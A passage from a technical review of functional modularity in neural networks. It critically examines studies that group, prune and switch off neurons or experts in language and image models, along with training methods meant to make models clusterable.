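Like MoEfication, predictivity ignores the neurons' output vectors. Two neurons could both detect that "bank" means the side of a river but push the model's predictions in unrelated directions.

This objection applies less to the Switch Transformer results, because the model's experts formed during training rather than by grouping similar neurons. But the router still sends the same tokens to all the neurons in an expert, which may have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues divided the untrained T5 model only at random, and it would have helped to apply MoEfication to it as well.

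### Damaging the groups

A better test is to disturb a group and measure what the model can no longer do. Zhang and colleagues did this in the last four layers of T5, which contain the neurons most predictive of the tasks. They split each layer into 96 groups, ranked the groups by their total predictivity on four data sets, and added random noise to every neuron in the top-ranked groups. Disturbing 10 percent of the groups in these layers, or about 3 percent of all groups in the model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30 points, to about the level of guessing.

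The damage extended to five data sets that were not used to choose the groups. Once the noise covered more than 6 percent of the neurons, disturbing whole groups also did more harm than disturbing the same number of individually selected neurons with high predictivity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the neurons in a group cooperate, but duplication could also explain this result. If several neurons in a group do the same work, adding noise to the whole group disturbs every copy, while adding it to scattered neurons leaves some copies intact.

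This experiment shows that the groups matter for language tasks in general. It doesn't show that they have separate functions, because Zhang and colleagues chose the groups for their total score on several tasks and measured the damage only on such tasks. Separate functions would show up as a double dissociation, in which damage to different groups impairs different tasks.

In an experiment on the Switch Transformer, the router was limited to certain experts in the last four layers, and the model was then fine-tuned on seven tasks. The average score was 74.45 with only the functional experts for each task, 72.78 with an equal number of other experts, and 73.23 with no restriction. The functional experts seem to be somewhat more useful, but the model lost less than half a point without them. Because the fine-tuning came after the restriction, the remaining experts could have learned to take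 over.

Designers can encourage stronger specialisation. *EMO* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model in which all tokens in a document must use the same pool of experts during pretraining. The experts came to specialise in subject areas, and small subsets still worked after the researchers removed the other experts.

### Which settles first, groups or neurons

Zhang and colleagues also trained both models from scratch to see when the specialisation appears. At each saved checkpoint, they ranked the groups and the individual neurons by predictivity, then correlated each ranking with its counterpart from the next checkpoint. The group ranking was largely stable (a correlation of 0.9) after about 15 percent of training, and the neuron ranking after about 75 percent. They suggest that a transformer first builds a coarse modular structure and then refines the functions of individual neurons.

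Averaging may explain some of the difference. A group's score is the mean of many neurons' scores, so random changes in single neurons mostly cancel out. Random groups of the same size did settle later than the real ones, but their averages are all close together, so even small changes can reorder them. Groups of similar neurons differ more from one another. For T5, Zhang and colleagues also applied the groups from the final checkpoint to all the earlier ones. The result is fair evidence that broad differences between parts of a layer appear early, but not that those parts are modules.

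### Fine-tuning with the groups

If the groups reflect real divisions of labour, they might help a model learn new tasks. Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, split one or two late feed-forward layers into 64 experts by k-means on the input vectors, and selected 16 or 32 of them for each token. In their main experiments they trained only small additions to the attention blocks, so the feed-forward weights did not change. The average score on eight language tasks was 85.09 for BERT-Large, up from 84.35 with ordinary fine-tuning, and 85.45 for GPT2-XL, up from 84.61. Llama-30B's score on MMLU rose from 56.18 to 57.11.

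The groups helped only during training. Merging the experts back into an ordinary layer afterwards preserved the gain, but splitting the layer after ordinary fine-tuning gave no gain on average. Qiu and colleagues think leaving out some neurons during training prevents those neurons from interfering with the new task. When they trained with the experts the router would normally reject, the results were worse than with ordinary fine-tuning.

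Random groups lowered the average score by 0.11 points, so sparse activation alone does not explain the gain. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because random groups also had a poor router. The router represents each expert by the average of its neurons' input vectors. That average is informative if the vectors are similar, as they are after k-means, but much less informative for a random group. An ideal router, like the one in the original MoEfication study, would have separated the effect of grouping from the effect of routing.

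In GPT2-XL, the benefit also depended on which layers had experts. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 78.87 on five tasks. Using experts in every second layer of its later half raised the score to 79.36, but using them in every second layer of the whole model lowered it to 78.17.

### Removing one subject from a model

Other researchers choose a function first, then look for neurons they can remove without affecting other functions. An exploratory project on Meta's OPT and Galactica language models tried to separate coding from general text. The researcher scored each feed-forward neuron by how often it was active on code compared with the Pile, a large mixture of texts, then removed the highest-scoring neurons. The researcher repeated this process because other parts of the model sometimes took over from those removed.

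The project's separability score is 0 if both abilities decline at the same rate and 100 if one disappears before the other declines at all. For code against general text, the score was about 45 to 65 in smaller models and reached 65 to 75 in larger ones. Python was much harder to separate from other code, with scores of 0 to 20 in small models and 20 to 35 in large ones. The general text came from the Pile, which contains code, so the scores for code against general text may understate how separable those abilities are. Removing attention heads separated the abilities less well than removing feed-forward neurons.

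In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) applied a similar method, selective pruning, to many subjects in Mistral 7B. They scored each neuron by the ratio of its average absolute activity on one type of text to its activity on the Pile. (The formula in the paper inverts this ratio, apparently by mistake.) They then removed the neurons most specific to that text until the model's accuracy at predicting it had fallen by about 20 percent. On average, they had to remove 3.4 percent of the feed-forward neurons. The table gives some of the effects as percentages of the original model's accuracy.

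| Text used to choose the neurons | Accuracy on that text | Accuracy on a related text or test | Accuracy on another text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts | 80 | professional medicine: 62 | GitHub code: 100 |
| StackExchange | 77 | GitHub code: 79 | European Parliament: 97 |
| PhilPapers (philosophy) | 78 | philosophy: 77 | European Parliament: 44 |
| FreeLaw (court opinions) | 78 | professional law: 100 | GitHub code: 98 |

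The first two rows fit the idea that related subjects share neurons and unrelated subjects don't, but the last two are exceptions. Removing the philosophy neurons harmed the model's predictions of European Parliament proceedings far more than removing the neurons chosen for those proceedings did, perhaps because the philosophy and Parliament collections both contain text in languages other than English. Removing the law neurons had no effect on a test of legal knowledge, so those neurons may be specific to the style of court opinions.

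Some apparent effects are probably noise. Accuracy on abstract algebra questions rose to 118 percent of the original after the code neurons were removed. Scores on this test change in steps of about 3.6 percent, which fits an original score of 28 correct answers, so the increase is about five questions.

Pochinkov and colleagues also selected neurons in an untrained copy of Mistral and measured how much the sets for different subjects overlapped. The pattern of overlaps partly matched that in the trained model. They see this as support for a weak form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which training refines useful structure already present in the random starting weights. A simpler explanation is that texts that share many words give an untrained network similar inputs and so activate many of the same neurons. Some of the overlap between related subjects therefore comes from the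 texts. The change with training is more informative. Most large overlaps between dissimilar subjects shrank, while those between similar subjects, such as the different medical collections, persisted or grew.

The same study tested whether the neurons for each subject fall into the same MoEfication groups. Pochinkov and colleagues split each Mistral layer into 128 groups, sorted the groups by how many of a subject's neurons they contained, and measured the area under the cumulative curve. If all of a subject's neurons were in one group, the area would be close to 1, and if every group had the same number, it would be 0.5. Random scattering gives more than 0.5 because some groups get more neurons than others by chance. With about 490 selected neurons per layer, I estimate it would give about 0.64.

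The untrained model is therefore the right comparison, and its neurons were less concentrated than the trained model's. In Mistral, subjects and groups matched most closely in the early and late layers and less closely in the middle. In a vision transformer, they matched most closely in the early layers.

Narrower subjects can have their own neurons too. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) identified neurons specific to particular cultures in three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Setting one culture's neurons to zero mainly harmed predictions of text about that culture, while removing random neurons had a negligible effect. About three quarters of the damage came from neurons specific to a culture but not to its language.

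### Neurons that matter for one kind of task

Newer studies select neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, because a neuron can be highly active without affecting it. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they multiplied the difference in activity between the two problems by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the answer is to that neuron. They kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task.

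The tasks belong to four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9 percent of their combined neurons on average, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks from different domains. Han and colleagues then replaced the activity of one task's neurons with their activity on the alternative problem and tested the model on every other task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percent on tasks from the same domain and 2.5 percent on tasks from other domains.

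| Domain of the disturbed neurons | Tasks | Drop within the domain (%) | Drop in other domains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This comes much closer to a double dissociation than the T5 experiment, because each domain's neurons mattered most to that domain. The results were similar whether the researchers set the neurons to zero or to their average activity. Clustering the tasks by shared neurons also largely recovered the four domains without using their labels.

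The separation is only partial. Even tasks from different domains shared about 60 times more than chance, since two randomly chosen sets of 0.1 percent would share only about 0.05 percent of their combined neurons. Some of the averages within domains also come from near-duplicate tasks. Formal reasoning, for example, includes the same kinds of arithmetic in digits and in words.

Shared vocabulary could produce a similar pattern, since social problems mention people and physical ones mention objects. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, which can represent such words but performed at chance on the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. GPT-2 represents meaning less well than the larger models, so this control alone cannot rule out the vocabulary explanation. However, the researchers also found that similarity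 between the prompts did not fully explain the overlaps.

Li and Subramani found a similar contrast between tasks in smaller models and showed that it depends on unit size. They extracted a circuit for each example of a task, kept the units that appeared in at least half of the circuits, and set those units to zero. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing another task's. They repeated the analysis with two methods of estimating each unit's importance, EAP-IG and RelP.

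| Unit | Specificity gap (points) | Share of an example's circuit that recurs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks | 0.7 (EAP-IG), 5.4 (RelP) | 88.6 (EAP-IG), 78.4 (RelP) |
| Single feed-forward neurons | 29.4 (EAP-IG), 26.8 (RelP) | 3.9 (EAP-IG), 4.5 (RelP) |

Examples of the same task consistently rely on the same whole components, but other tasks use those components too. The neurons they rely on are specific to the task but vary from example to example. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. Different tasks can therefore need the same block but rely on different neurons inside it, which a graph of whole components cannot show.

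The low consistency is a problem for the idea that each task has its own module of neurons. Removing the few neurons that recur across examples lowers accuracy substantially, but most of the neurons in any one example's circuit are not among them. The recurring neurons are also not completely specific to their task. In Gemma-2-2B, addition and the three multiple-choice tasks lost 26 to 31 percent of their accuracy when another task's neurons were removed, compared with 55 to 100 percent when their own were removed. Han and colleagues may have found much less damage across domains because they used larger models, smaller sets of neurons or different tasks.

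The circuits also depend on the method used to find them. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.16 at the level of neurons, where 1 would mean identical circuits. At the level of whole components, the overlap was 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, features from sparse autoencoders were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

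### Groups found without choosing the tasks first

All these selections begin with a list of tasks or subjects, so they cannot show whether the model is divided along those lines. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) grouped the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct first, then had a language model summarise the texts that activated each group most. With 10 groups, one was about writing in general, which split into creative, formal and professional writing when the number of groups was raised to 20. These labels describe when a group is active, and the researcher's choice of 10 or 20 groups determines how fine the divisions are.

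In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) combined this approach with causal tests. They ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the five neurons in each layer with the largest estimated effect on the next token. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, which avoids the bias towards frequently active neurons in MoEfication's co-activation graph. They then used the Leiden algorithm to divide the graph of these links into communities, which can span many layers.

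A community had to prove both necessary and sufficient on new prompts. It was necessary if removing it substantially changed the model's prediction, and sufficient if keeping it while removing nearly all other feed-forward neurons in the same layers left the prediction almost unchanged. The researchers measured the change as KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. In the sufficiency test, they also kept a few neurons that matter for a large share of all prompts. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) likewise reports a small set of neurons that stay highly active across different tasks.

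One community of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". On random prompts ending in "an", removing these six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four of the generally important neurons, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median of 0.053. The community is also specific to "an", since 99.7 percent of the prompts on which it passed both tests ended in that word. Other communities close brackets, add numbers or copy names from earlier in the text.

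Removing any one of the six neurons hardly changes the predictions, because the others compensate. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting. This redundancy suggests that a group can have a clear function without being a structural module, since neurons that each promote the same words don't need strong connections to one another. Checking for such connections would be easy, because six neurons in six different layers have only 15 virtual weights between them. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

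Communities of up to 128 neurons passed the tests on 10.3 percent of new prompts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. That share includes prompts on which the community accounts for the contribution of only one layer. It falls to 3.3 percent if the community must account for the contributions of at least 12 layers. Many of the functions are also narrow. Of the communities the researchers classified, 42 percent complete common phrases and 20 percent make particular words less likely, while fewer than 4 percent retrieve information or compute something.

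The method analyzes only the last token of each prompt, so it misses groups that work across several positions. It also assigns each neuron to only one community at each setting of the algorithm, although a neuron may take part in several functions. The prompts without a community may therefore depend on groups that the search could not find, or on computations spread over too many neurons to form a small group.

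## Training language models to be clusterable

Ordinary training has not been shown to give language models strong modules, so some researchers train models to be modular by rewarding them for concentrating weight inside chosen groups. This can bring a language model's clusterability score close to its maximum. But the resulting clusters have shown little sign of separate functions, probably in part because of the residual stream.

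### Penalties and planted clusters in small networks

Filan and colleagues tried two methods on image networks. One adds a penalty based on the eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, the matrix that spectral clustering uses. If a graph consists of *k* disconnected pieces, its *k* smallest eigenvalues are zero. More generally, the smaller the *k*th eigenvalue, the easier it is to cut the graph into *k* groups. In the six-neuron network, the second eigenvalue is 0.4, the same as the n-cut of the best split. Halving the four small weights lowers both to 0.22.

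Gradient descent can reduce an eigenvalue of the Laplacian because the eigenvalue changes smoothly with the weights. The Laplacian has a symmetric version with the same eigenvalues. If an eigenvalue λ of this symmetric matrix occurs only once and has unit eigenvector *u*, the derivative of λ with respect to the matrix is *uu*ᵀ, and the chain rule then gives a gradient for every weight.

The penalty on a ReLU network can fall without any change in what the network computes, because rescaling a neuron's input and output weights in opposite directions can make some weights so small that cutting them adds little to the penalty. To prevent this, Filan and colleagues rescaled every hidden neuron after each training step so that the vector of its input weights and bias had a Euclidean norm of √2.

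They penalized the second, third and fourth eigenvalues in perceptrons with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. Each row of the table gives averages over ten networks, and the n-cuts are for 12 clusters.

| Penalty | Pruned | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all their shuffles | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7 |
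| no | yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4 |
| yes | no | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9 |
| yes | yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6 |

With pruning, the penalty increased clusterability by both absolute and relative measures. The error rate rose from 6.6 to 10.4 percent, though Filan and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small. Without pruning, the penalized networks were less clusterable than networks made by randomly shuffling their weights. The penalty had evidently made the weights so uneven in size that shuffling them produced a network that was easier to divide into clusters.

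These networks were tiny because computing the eigenvalues was slow. Filan and colleagues discovered only when the paper was ready that a coding problem had caused most of the slowness, so the method may be practical for larger networks.

The other method creates clusters before training starts. It randomly assigns each hidden neuron one of *c* tags. It then multiplies weights between neurons with different tags by a number β below 1, and weights between neurons with the same tag by 1 + (1 − β)(*c* − 1), which keeps the average size of the weights the same. For perceptrons, Filan and colleagues used ten tags and β = 0.6, so the second factor was 4.6. About 46 percent of the weight between hidden layers was therefore between neurons with the same tag when training started, instead of 10 percent.

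After ordinary training and pruning on MNIST, these perceptrons had an average n-cut of 5.75, compared with 9.20 for shuffled versions of them and 8.88 for perceptrons with a standard initialization. Accuracy hardly changed (98.3 against 98.4 percent). The effect was much larger than that of the eigenvalue penalty, but it mainly shows that training preserves much of a planted arrangement. The experiment did not test whether the planted groups took on different functions.

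Planting worked poorly in convolutional networks. Small convolutional networks trained on MNIST had an n-cut of 10.53 before pruning, against 10.66 for their shuffles, and after pruning they were less clusterable than their shuffles. No VGG network was more clusterable than all of its shuffles. The comparison with perceptrons is not quite fair, because the convolutional networks used β = 0.8, which puts only 28 percent of the weight inside the groups at the start.

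### The clusterability loss

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, the first version of *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, fix the clusters in advance as equal, contiguous blocks, without using eigenvalues. In a layer of 64 neurons with four clusters, neurons 1 to 16 form the first cluster, neurons 17 to 32 the second, and so on. In a new network, it doesn't matter which neurons are assigned to which cluster, because their order is arbitrary. A trained model already has its weights in place, so fine-tuning has to move them into blocks unrelated to any groups the model may already contain.

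With fixed clusters, the within-cluster share C is a simple function of the weights, and training can minimize

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}-\lambda C$$

The task loss is the usual cross-entropy, and λ sets the strength of the reward for modularity. The image models use a λ of 20, which makes the reward very strong. Raising C from 0.25 to 0.95 lowers the total loss by 14, while a ten-class classifier that guesses at random has a task loss of about 2.3.

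The loss applies only to chosen weight matrices. Golechha and colleagues clustered one fully connected layer in the image classifier. In GPT-2 small, they tracked C for the input matrices of all feed-forward blocks. In a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, they made both attention and feed-forward matrices modular.

Pythia-70m, whose scores had been close to chance, reached these values after two epochs of fine-tuning:

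| Clusters *k* | C | Estimated share of absolute weight between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.983 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.966 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.963 | 28% |
| 6 | 0.955 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.946 | 39% |

The rough calculation in the last column makes the scores look less perfect. C squares the weights, so even many small weights between clusters barely affect it. The calculation assumes that the weights within clusters and the weights between them have distributions of the same shape and differ only in scale. With eight clusters, a C of 0.946 then means a typical weight between clusters is about 9 percent as large as one within a cluster. But there are seven times as many weights between clusters, so together they make up 39 percent of the absolute weight. If fine-tuning instead left a few large weights between clusters and removed the rest, the true share would be much lower.

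The addition model reached a C of 1, meaning that its clusters do not interact at all. When Golechha and colleagues analysed its embeddings in terms of sine and cosine waves, the pattern closely matched the one earlier researchers had found in an ordinary model. Golechha and colleagues conclude that both models learned the same algorithm, but argue that the modular version should still be easier to interpret because an analyst would have fewer possible circuits to search. That is a benefit in principle, but the matching patterns also suggest that the weights became perfectly modular without any visible change in how the model solves the task.

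### Smaller circuits in image models

The best evidence that the loss makes networks simpler comes from the image classifier. For each CIFAR-10 class, Golechha and colleagues pruned every connection that did not contribute to recognising it and counted the remaining parameters. The circuits of the model trained without the loss were on average 61 percent larger than those of the model trained with it, and between 33 and 90 percent larger for individual classes. On MNIST the average difference was about 38 percent.

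They argue that the loss cannot have shrunk the circuits merely by removing weights between clusters, because only 1,024 of the model's 271,424 parameters, or 0.4 percent, lie between clusters. But in a 64 × 64 matrix with four equal clusters, 1,024 is the number of weights inside the clusters. The other 3,072, or 1.1 percent of the model's parameters, lie between them. The circuits also contain only about 1 percent of the parameters or less, so missing weights between clusters could explain a large part of the difference in circuit size.

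To test what each cluster does, Golechha and colleagues also ran the classifier with only that cluster active, and then with only that cluster switched off. The model could recognise trucks using one cluster alone, and could not recognise them without it. Another cluster specialised mainly in ships but also helped with airplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have a pointed front. But groups of neurons also specialised in classes in the model trained without the loss, so the specialisation cannot be attributed to the loss.

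The loss did somewhat better in an independent experiment. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, applied it to a larger convolutional network and 100 ImageNet classes, with four clusters in each of two layers. They assigned each class to the cluster that was most often the most active on it, then switched clusters off one at a time. In the earlier layer, accuracy fell by 37.4 points on a cluster's own classes and 15.5 points on the others, a gap of 21.9 points, compared with 10.6 points in an ordinary network. In the later layer, the gap was 13.9 points with the loss and 6.8 points in the ordinary network.

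So the clusters were more specialised than arbitrary groups, but a few of them handled most of the classes, which the method was meant to divide more evenly. The classes were distributed as if the earlier layer had only 2.5 clusters and the later one 1.7, compared with 3.4 and 3.3 in the ordinary network.

### Switching clusters off in language models

The same tests gave weaker results in language models. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-1B with four clusters on chemistry questions sorted by topic, to test whether the clusters would specialise in topics. The clusters did not specialise in either the modular or the ordinary model, and the modular model also performed worse. Golechha and colleagues suspect that clusters specialise only when the relevant features are already localised.

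The GPT-2 results are harder to interpret because the paper explains them in two opposite ways. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text, then kept one cluster active at a time. For each sample that the full model predicted correctly, they counted how many of the four clusters passed the test or, by the paper's other explanation, how many failed it. In a related figure, the count is four for about 30 percent of samples in the ordinary model and about 1 percent in the modular one.

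According to the main text, the number is how many clusters can predict the sample alone. On that reading, the ordinary model's clusters are often interchangeable, while most samples in the modular model depend on one or two particular clusters, a sign of specialisation. According to Appendix G, the number is how many clusters *fail* alone. On that reading, the ordinary model often needs several clusters together, while in the modular model three of the four can often predict the sample alone, which would make its clusters redundant rather than specialised.

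The appendix describes the calculation step by step, so its reading is probably right. But that reading fits badly with another result in the same paper. With only one cluster active in layer 5, the modular GPT-2 did much worse than the ordinary model, and about 80 percent of the samples could not be predicted by any single cluster. In the other comparisons, including those with three clusters active, the modular models were only very slightly worse than the ordinary ones.

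The residual stream also makes this kind of test less informative than it is for an image classifier. Every signal in the classifier has to pass through the clustered layer, whereas GPT-2's residual stream carries the embedding and the output of every earlier block past layer 5 even if all of that layer's feed-forward neurons are switched off. A cluster can therefore seem sufficient for a prediction that needed none of those neurons. Switching off all four clusters would show how often this happens.

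### How the claim changed

These mixed results led Golechha and colleagues to reverse their main conclusion. The project began with a workshop paper by Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, which covered only MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used a slightly different procedure. The researchers trained the network for one epoch, found clusters by spectral clustering, and then trained for ten more epochs with the added loss, which raised the score to 0.99. They reported that the clusters had learned different, disjoint and smaller circuits.

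The first 2025 version extended the work to transformers and still concluded that the loss splits a layer into simpler, more interpretable clusters. By the July revision, the title no longer included "aids interpretability", and the paper concluded that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected".

The revision keeps the claim about smaller circuits, which is still based on the CIFAR-10 figures from 2024. It also repeats the claim that modularity did not reduce overall performance, although the Gemma result contradicts this. Golechha and colleagues suggest that the results may have been disappointing because their measure works at the wrong level of detail, but the layout of a transformer suggests a more specific explanation.

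### How the stream can remix the clusters

Perfect scores on single matrices do not rule out crossed groups, and any matrix that the loss leaves out can mix the clusters completely. Take a stream with two coordinates and feed-forward blocks with two neurons each. In every block, neuron 1 reads only coordinate 1 and neuron 2 reads only coordinate 2, both with weight 1, so every input matrix has a C of 1. If the loss does not cover the output matrices, neuron 1 may write (1, 1) to the stream and neuron 2 may write (1, −1). The virtual weights from one block's neurons to the next block's are then

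$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

All four have size 1, so half of the squared weight crosses between the clusters, as it would by chance. A loss on GPT-2's feed-forward input matrices does not prevent this.

Penalizing the output matrices as well would close that path between clusters, but attention provides another. A head's value and output matrices can read from one cluster's coordinates at an earlier token and write to another cluster's coordinates at the current one. Its query and key matrices can combine information from all the clusters to determine where the head attends. Even without attention, normalization lets a large value in one cluster weaken the signals in the others.

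The clusters also start with the same information. The embedding writes to all the coordinates, so each cluster can receive its own description of the current token, and the last matrix adds up their contributions to the prediction. Nothing in the loss discourages several clusters from doing the same job. If Appendix G's interpretation of the GPT-2 figure is right, several clusters ended up doing roughly the same job.

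### What a consistent penalty would cost

A penalty would have to divide the stream coordinates the same way everywhere to produce modules that span the whole model. Contiguous blocks already give every feed-forward input matrix the same division, since the first quarter of the coordinates always forms the first cluster. The feed-forward output matrices would have to use that division too. Each attention head would need to belong to one cluster, with its query, key, value and output matrices limited to that cluster's coordinates.

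GPT-2 small would divide evenly into four such clusters, each with 192 coordinates, 3 heads per layer and 768 neurons per layer. If the penalty removed every connection between them, the model would become four narrow transformers running side by side, sharing only the normalization scale, the embedding and the final output matrix. About 21 million of the roughly 85 million weights in the attention and feed-forward blocks would remain.

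The loss of capacity could be greater than the number of weights suggests, because a model that relies on superposition needs many nearly perpendicular directions for its features. Golechha and colleagues use a standard result, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, to estimate how many such directions fit into *n* dimensions. For a permitted error ε, the number is at least about

$$m\approx e^{\varepsilon^2 n/8}$$

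With ε = 0.5, the formula guarantees about 26 billion directions in 768 dimensions, but only about 400 in 192. Four separate 192-dimensional clusters would have about 1,600 in total. These are lower bounds, so a real model could fit more in both cases. The drop also assumes that each feature stays inside one cluster, as a module requires.

Golechha and colleagues add a similar argument about ReLU networks, which divide the space of inputs into regions and compute a linear function on each. They count the possible patterns of active neurons in each cluster and sum the counts, which gives far fewer patterns than an undivided layer has. This seems to overstate the loss of expressiveness, since the clusters can be in any combination of states and the counts should therefore be multiplied. Modular layers are still less expressive, though, because they have less freedom to place the boundaries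 between regions.

A softer penalty could keep some connections between clusters, and with them some of this capacity, but researchers would then have to decide how many of these connections a model can have and still count as clusterable.

### How much separation specialisation needs

In the toy network with two modules, specialisation required almost complete separation. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), the first version of the study, used modules of 100 neurons instead of 25. On two of its three measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, out of a maximum of 0.5. By the formula for this network, that is fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction between the modules. The third measure, based on which weights a network needs to recognise one of the digits, rose earlier, but not by much until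 Q was about 0.4.

Pythia's best score can be converted to roughly the same scale. With two equal modules, Q is the share of connections inside the modules minus 0.5. If that share is measured by squared weight, a C of 0.983 corresponds to a Q of 0.483. If it is measured by absolute weight, the estimated 12 percent between clusters gives a Q of about 0.38. Both are below the toy network's threshold of 0.49. That threshold may not apply to a language model, which is a very different network, but a score that looks nearly perfect may still be too low for specialisation.

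In the later version of the study, Béna and Goodman found other conditions that favour specialisation and that a language model may not meet. Modules specialised most when the two inputs were statistically independent, each module received only its own input, and resources were scarce. When both modules received both digits, they specialised much less, and how much depended mainly on their size. They divided the work only when one module was too small to recognise both digits.

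Clusters in a transformer resemble the modules with shared input, because they can all receive information about every token. Features of a text, such as its subject, style and vocabulary, also tend to be correlated. Separating the weights more strictly might therefore achieve little unless something also pushed each cluster to do only part of the computation.

### Other ways to train for modules

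Brain-inspired modular training rewards short connections instead of fixed clusters. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, give every neuron a position in space and penalize each connection by its length times the absolute value of its weight. Every few hundred steps, the method also swaps neurons within a layer if this shortens the connections. Modules can then form wherever they suit the task, and a researcher can see them by drawing the network.

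On simple problems this works well. A network that had to compute two formulas with no shared variables split into two separate parts. Accuracy on MNIST fell only slightly, from 98.5 to 98.0 percent, but the error on a formula with nested steps rose about tenfold, from a very low level.

Visibly separate modules can still depend on one another. A perceptron trained on addition modulo 59 developed three parallel modules, and removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100 percent to between 15 and 34 percent, so none of the three could solve the task alone. Liu and colleagues compare the arrangement to a vote that corrects errors.

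They also applied the method to the linear layers of a transformer with two layers, one head and 32 stream coordinates, which had to infer a slope from a single example. The error rose from 0.00007 to 0.00018, and the drawing made it easy to see which neurons were active. The test was very small, and larger transformers would be harder to rearrange than perceptrons because swapping two stream coordinates means swapping them in every layer at once. A swap that shortens the connections in one layer may therefore lengthen them in another.

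Gradient routing controls which parts of a network learn from which data. As Rossigneux and Haroun describe it, the researcher supplies masks that depend on the training example and limit which parameters that example's gradient can change. This places a given ability in a chosen part of the network, so the researcher has to know in advance which abilities to separate.

Rossigneux and Haroun's own method lets groups of neurons compete for inputs, without telling them which inputs to take. It measures how active each group is on an input and converts these activities into probabilities *q(x)*. Writing H for entropy, which is high when probabilities are spread evenly, it adds a multiple of this term to the loss:

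$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{route}}=\text{average of }H(q(x))-H(\text{average of }q(x))$$

Minimizing the first part makes the choice of group clear for each input, and the second part keeps all the groups in use. In each layer, only the most active group stays on, both during and after training, so each group has to work without the others.

One experiment measured how much the choice of group reveals about an image's class, using 100 ImageNet classes and four groups in one layer. The maximum possible with four groups is about 1.39 nats.

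| Training | Accuracy (%) | Information about the class (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8 | 0.036 |
| Clusterability loss | 57.7 | 0.049 |
| Competing groups | 57.8 | 0.649 |

This measure favors the competing groups because their training directly shapes which group is most active. How well each group works alone is better evidence. When all the groups stayed on during training, they also became associated with classes, but they worked less well when only one stayed on at test time. Specialized groups can therefore still rely on each other unless training forces them to work separately.

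The method also worked in a small vision transformer, which reached 80.3 percent accuracy, compared with 80.7 percent under ordinary training. The method places no restriction on the weights, so groups can share the whole residual stream and still be usable separately. However, Rossigneux and Haroun routed at most three layers and did not test language models. The nearest equivalent among language models is EMO, a mixture-of-experts model whose small subsets of experts also work alone.
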